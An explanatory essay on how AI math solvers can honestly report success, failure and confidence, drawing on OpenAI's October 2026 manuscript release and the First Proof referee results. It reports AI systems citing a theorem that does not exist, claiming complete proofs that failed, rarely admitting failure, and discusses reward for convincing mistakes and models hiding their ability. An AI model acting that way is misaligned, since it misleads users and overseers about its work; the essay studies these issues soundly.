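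Probes for factual knowledge don't carry over to mathematics either. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) trained a probe on trivia questions to predict whether a model would answer correctly. It also worked on questions about cities and birth years, but it was barely better than chance on the math problems in GSM8K. Models seem to represent knowing a fact differently from being able to complete a calculation.

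Success may be easier to predict once the model has started to work. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) examined attempts at school mathematics problems in which the model had not stated an answer within the first 48 tokens. A probe on the hidden states predicted success with an AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.64 for a word-frequency classifier that read the same text. But the paper concludes that, across different questions, hidden states don't predict success better than every program that reads only the visible text.

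Telling models to abstain also had less effect on hard problems than on flawed ones. When Zhang and colleagues tried an instruction that encouraged abstention, none of the four models abstained on any problem it would otherwise have got wrong. With their hidden-state classifier, the abstention rate on these problems rose to between 97% and 99%. Whenever the classifier predicted failure, a program, rather than the model, began the reply with a statement that the question was beyond the model's ability.

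## What an honest solver can say as problems get harder

A solver that has noticed a flaw or run out of ideas still has to choose what to tell the person who asked. In 1769 Leonhard Euler conjectured that three fourth powers of positive whole numbers never add up to another fourth power. By 1967 mathematicians had searched for a counterexample up to 220,000⁴ and found none. In 1988 Noam Elkies found one with numbers of up to eight digits, and Roger Frye then found the smallest:

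95,800⁴ + 217,519⁴ + 414,560⁴ = 422,481⁴.

The searchers of 1967 could truthfully report how far they had looked, and that report is still true, but they would have been wrong to claim that no solution exists.

### Five statements and how to check them

| Statement | What the solver needs | How a listener can check it |
|---|---|---|
| "Here is a solution" | A witness | Test the witness |
| "No solution exists" | A certificate of impossibility | Check every step of the certificate |
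| "The question is flawed, here" | A contradiction, or two cases that fit the question but have different answers | Check the contradiction or the two cases |
| "I searched this far and found none" | A record of the search | Inspect the record or repeat part of the search |
| "I am 30% confident" | A well-founded estimate | Compare many such estimates with the results |

Anyone with a computer can confirm Frye's solution in a moment, without trusting Frye. A flaw in a question is often just as easy to confirm. If someone forgets to say that the numbers must be positive, for example, 0⁴ + 0⁴ + 1⁴ = 1⁴ is also a solution, though probably not one they wanted.

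A search report is useful only if it describes the search. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) describes how its test of open problems is run. As of July 2026, each model got four runs per problem, with up to a million tokens of output per run, and could use Python, a command line and web search. Someone with access to the same model can repeat the test, though another four runs may give different results.

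No single problem can show whether "I am 30% confident" was a good estimate. Among 100 answers with that label, a calibrated solver would usually get between 21 and 39 right. Checking against that range would expose a solver whose true success rate is 60%, but one whose true rate is 35% would usually pass.

### Whether honesty ever requires a proof of impossibility

One could conclude that an honest solver never has to prove that a problem is impossible, as long as it claims no more than its evidence supports. The main argument is that a solver can always meet this standard. Even when theorems about undecidable questions limit what it can prove, it can still report its own work truthfully. For example, it can report that it has used up its budget, whatever the answer is.

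A true report can mislead. "I looked for a counterexample and found none" is true after ten seconds, but a listener may assume the search took a week. An honest report therefore has to include how far the solver looked and by what method. It should also include how often that method succeeds on similar problems, if the solver knows.

The solver also has to judge how strong its evidence is. Making up the 30% figure is dishonest even if the figure happens to be right, while a careful but poor estimate is honest and still misinforms the listener. Good estimates therefore matter more when proof is not required, and like proofs, they can be hard to obtain.

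Some listeners do need a proof. An engineer may have to know that no sequence of commands can open both doors of an airlock at once, and "I found none" isn't enough to approve the design. That is a reason to keep looking for a proof, but it doesn't make "I found none" a dishonest report.

The claim is defensible against these objections if the report describes the search. A solver without a certificate of impossibility should also say something weaker than "no solution exists", because in mathematics listeners take those words to mean that someone has proved it. In everyday speech, people can say "there are no unicorns" without a proof and not mislead anyone.

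### What codes of conduct ask

Published codes for AI models set a similar standard. The first version of OpenAI's Model Spec (2024), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, ranks five outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. Right-or-wrong grading gives the last three the same score. Under Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models (2026), the models should not convey more or less confidence than they have. They may also report that they see no way to do a task as specified, which doesn't require showing that the task is impossible.

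Codes for models don't cover what a company leaves out when it announces results. If it publishes ten correct proofs without mentioning 990 failures, readers will overestimate the model. The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), made up of nine mathematicians who advise AI companies without pay, addressed this problem in September 2026. OpenAI had approached some of them about an advisory board, and they set up an independent group instead.

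AGMAI asked mathematicians for their views and received more than 600 replies. Its *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) recommends that a company publish the prompts, a summary of the model's reasoning, the time taken and the estimated cost for every result. It also recommends that a company releasing many results at once explain how it chose the problems and report how many others of comparable difficulty its models tried and failed to solve.

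### The same checker on harder problems

The number of failures matters because it affects how far one can trust the successes. Suppose a checker passes every valid solution and 5% of invalid ones. If 60% of 1,000 attempts are valid, it passes 600 valid solutions and 20 invalid ones, so 97% of the accepted solutions are valid. On harder problems, the same checker gives much worse results:

| Valid attempts out of 1,000 | Invalid attempts that pass | Share of accepted solutions that are valid |
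|---|---|---|
| 600 | 20 | 97% |
| 200 | 40 | 83% |
| 50 | about 48 | 51% |
| 10 | about 50 | 17% |

The checker's error rate stays the same as problems get harder, but it receives more invalid attempts and fewer valid ones. A listener who learned to trust accepted solutions on easy problems will therefore trust them too much on hard ones.

Harder problems also make it more difficult for the solver to stay honest. Suppose developers reward a model whenever the checker accepts its solution, and the checker accepts 5% of invalid solutions. When 60% of attempts are valid, about one reward in 31 goes to an invalid solution. When only 5% are valid, nearly half of the rewards do, so training encourages convincing mistakes almost as often as real solutions. On a problem the model cannot solve, an invalid proof still has a 5% chance of a reward, while "I could not solve this" usually earns nothing.

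A solver can help the listener by withholding attempts it doubts. Suppose 50 of 1,000 attempts are valid, and the checker accepts all of those plus 5% of the invalid ones. If the solver submits everything, 51% of accepted solutions are valid. If it withholds four fifths of the invalid attempts, the checker passes about 10 of the remaining 190, and the valid share rises to 84%. Cutting the checker's error rate from 5% to 1% would have the same effect. But the solver has to recognize which attempts are invalid, and the listener loses any valid solution it withholds by mistake.

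### OpenAI's release of October 2026

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model on 372 open problems. The company said it had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent.

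The model thus made progress on about 9% of the problems. Leech and colleagues contrast this with a 45% rate in an earlier OpenAI announcement. They also report that the release fully solves 63% of the 372 problems and settles special cases of another 27%. Full solutions therefore cover about 6% of the 4,000. Publishing a special case and labeling it as one is an honest way to report partial failure, and it gives other mathematicians something to build on.

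If the model had written a supposed proof for every problem, and the checker with the 5% error rate had been the only filter, about 180 false results would have passed alongside the 372 good ones. The known errors are far fewer. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day, and by 10 October Leech and colleagues had counted 14 others that needed repairs. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error invalidated an argument in one of the withdrawn manuscripts and a construction that the other two relied on. These figures include only errors that people found in the first few days.

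Computer-checkable proofs largely remove the problem of the weak checker. Leech and colleagues put the share with a complete proof in Lean at 42%, and a later count gives about 45%. Lean almost never accepts an invalid proof, so readers can trust a proof it accepts even if the model failed on thousands of other problems. People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the original question, but this is much less work than checking the proof. One of the manuscripts takes 199 pages to show that a large region contains no zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which is closely tied to the distribution of primes, but the formal statement of the result takes only nine lines.

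For the remaining manuscripts, OpenAI did adjust its claims to the evidence. It warns in its notes on the release that results without a formal proof may contain errors (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors*).

The release also contains a proof that no algorithm can decide which polynomial equations have solutions in fractions. Mathematicians had known this for whole numbers since 1970. The new proof is 62 pages long and depends on two other papers from the same release, so checking it means checking all three. The withdrawn manuscripts show how one mistake can spread through papers that depend on each other.

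OpenAI has said much less about the roughly 3,600 problems on which it published no result. Its *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* mentions only that the accompanying files give "statistics about the number of attempted problems". The announcement doesn't say whether the model reported failure on those problems or wrote false proofs that somebody then discarded. OpenAI published summaries of the model's reasoning for ten successful results, but summaries for ten failures would have been more useful for judging the model's honesty.

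The model's failure on those problems also doesn't show that they are unsolvable. A solver that succeeds on about one problem in eleven provides little evidence of unsolvability when it fails on another, by the usual formula for a failed search. In September, for example, OpenAI set its agents to work on every open Millennium Prize problem, famous questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, quotes OpenAI's report that the agents solved that problem, about equations for the flow of fluids, after some 88 hours. They did not prove the Riemann hypothesis, also on the list, but the October release contains a major step towards it, the result about the zeros of the zeta function.

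### What AI systems wrote when they failed

First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, tests AI systems on current research problems whose solutions have not yet been published, and shows what the systems write when they fail. In the first round, in February 2026, companies ran the tests themselves. dig.watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reports that OpenAI considered at least five of its ten proofs likely to be correct, but that experts had rejected one it had been confident about.

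For the second round, in June, the organizers ran the systems themselves and recruited 30 expert referees. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) contains the problems, answers, costs and a summary of the referees' reports on each answer. Three of the four systems were programs by university teams that call existing models many times, and the fourth was OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro with a single prompt. An answer passed if it needed at most minor revisions.

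| System | Passed | Failed | Failures with an admission, according to the summaries | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | 6 | 3 | 1 | $3,186 |
| UCLA Moonshot Harness | 5 | 5 | 1 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 5 | 5 | 0 | $117 |
| Momus (Princeton) | 1 | 9 | 3 | $1,014 |

ProofCouncil has only nine answers because of a technical fault. Of the 39 answers, 22 failed, and the summaries mention a clear admission in only five of these. The true number may be higher, since the referees were judging the mathematics, not the honesty. But a program had inserted disclaimers into some of Momus's answers after a malfunction, so some of its admissions may not have come from the model. One of Momus's answers was labelled partial at the start, but the rest was mostly written as if it were complete.

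The contrast was sharpest on a geometry problem that no system solved. ProofCouncil spent $951 on it, made some progress and stated clearly that it had not proved the main result. ChatGPT spent $10 and quoted a theorem that was essentially the statement it had to prove. It attributed the theorem to an earlier paper by the mathematician who posed the problem, but that paper contains no such theorem.

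Another problem shows why claiming less can be better. Some weights add up to 1, and each is kept independently with probability p. The problem is to find every p for which the kept total is at least p with probability at least p, whatever the weights are. The value 0.4 fails because, with three equal weights, the total reaches 0.4 only if at least two are kept, which has a 35.2% chance. The mathematicians who posed the problem had proved that all values up to 10⁻⁴⁶ work. They suspect that a proof for every value up to 1/3 would be about as hard as a conjecture that has been open for almost 40 years.

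ProofCouncil proved that the statement is true for fractions such as 1/4 and 2/7, found counterexamples for all values between 1/3 and 1 except 1/2, and passed. The UCLA system and ChatGPT tried to cover everything up to 1/3 using results that their cited sources don't contain, and both failed. Momus gave a valid proof for 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, but also conjectured that no other values except 0 work. ProofCouncil's result for 2/7 shows that this is false, and the referees rejected Momus's answer.

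OpenAI's prompt may have contributed to ChatGPT's lack of admissions. It told the model to work very hard and not to return "until a complete proof is achieved". A model that follows this instruction can't report a failure, although under OpenAI's own code no answer is better than a confident wrong one. ProofCouncil and the UCLA system both relied mainly on the same model, and of their eight failed answers in total, two admitted failure, one from each system. So the model can admit failure, but the difference between two out of eight and ChatGPT's none out of five is far too small to show that the prompt was the cause.

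Abouzaid and colleagues also noticed that the answers often explained routine steps in great detail and the hardest ones only briefly. In an answer about random processes, ChatGPT claimed a complete proof but misquoted a theorem at the key point. The theorem covers almost all starting points, but the proof needed it to cover all of them. The referees wrote in their summary that a non-expert would have had trouble finding this mistake. So the assumption that the checker stays equally good on harder problems is probably too optimistic when the checker is a person.

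### Does abstaining waste ability?

A solver that gives up too easily will miss problems it could have solved. In *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*, Howlett (2026) writes that a basic language model given an unsolved problem will either respond that it is too hard or invent an answer. The university teams' programs counter this by using other models to check the work and prompt the first one to continue. ProofCouncil passed one more problem than ChatGPT this way, at about 27 times the total cost.

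But a solver can try hard and still report honestly. The one problem on which ProofCouncil plainly admitted failure was also its most expensive. Whether to keep working and what to claim afterwards are separate decisions, and a user could prompt for both effort and honesty, for instance by requesting a full proof or, failing that, an exact account of what is missing.

How often a solver should submit a doubtful answer depends on how much work it takes to check. If Lean can check it, a thousand wrong attempts waste only computing time, so a model with a 1% chance of success should usually try. First Proof needed experts to meet for two days to grade 39 answers. Referees read fewer than two answers for each valid one when 60% are valid, but 20 when only 5% are. If a solver doesn't state its doubts, the referees have to do this extra work.

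### Can anyone verify that a solver could not do it?

"I could not solve this" is harder to verify than it sounds, because it is a claim about every attempt the solver might have made. A single later success would refute it, just as a single solution would refute "no solution exists". The solver may also have stopped early or hidden what it can do.

In April, the organizers of First Proof gave the candidate problems to several public models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, with a limit of 30 minutes. None of them solved any of the ten problems later used in the test. About a month later, Momus, which uses a preview version of Gemini 3.1 Pro, solved one of the ten for $115. The problem was to determine whether certain spaces can always be shrunk to a point, and a counterexample was enough to settle it. The April result therefore showed only that Gemini had not solved the problem in 30 minutes, and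 it would have been false to say that Gemini could not solve it.

A listener should therefore ask what the solver did, because records can confirm the answer. First Proof ran every system on machines it controlled and published the logs, along with the source code of the university teams' programs. These records show how much work went into each failure, though they don't rule out that a model held something back.

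A solver also has little reason to hide a solution if reporting one is rewarded much more than admitting failure. This argument is weaker when the solver could gain by seeming less capable than it is, for example if its developers would restrict a more capable model.

Outsiders can't repeat the search on OpenAI's roughly 3,600 unsolved problems because the company has not released the model. If another solver settles one of them, that will show the problem could be solved, but not whether OpenAI's model could have solved it with more time.
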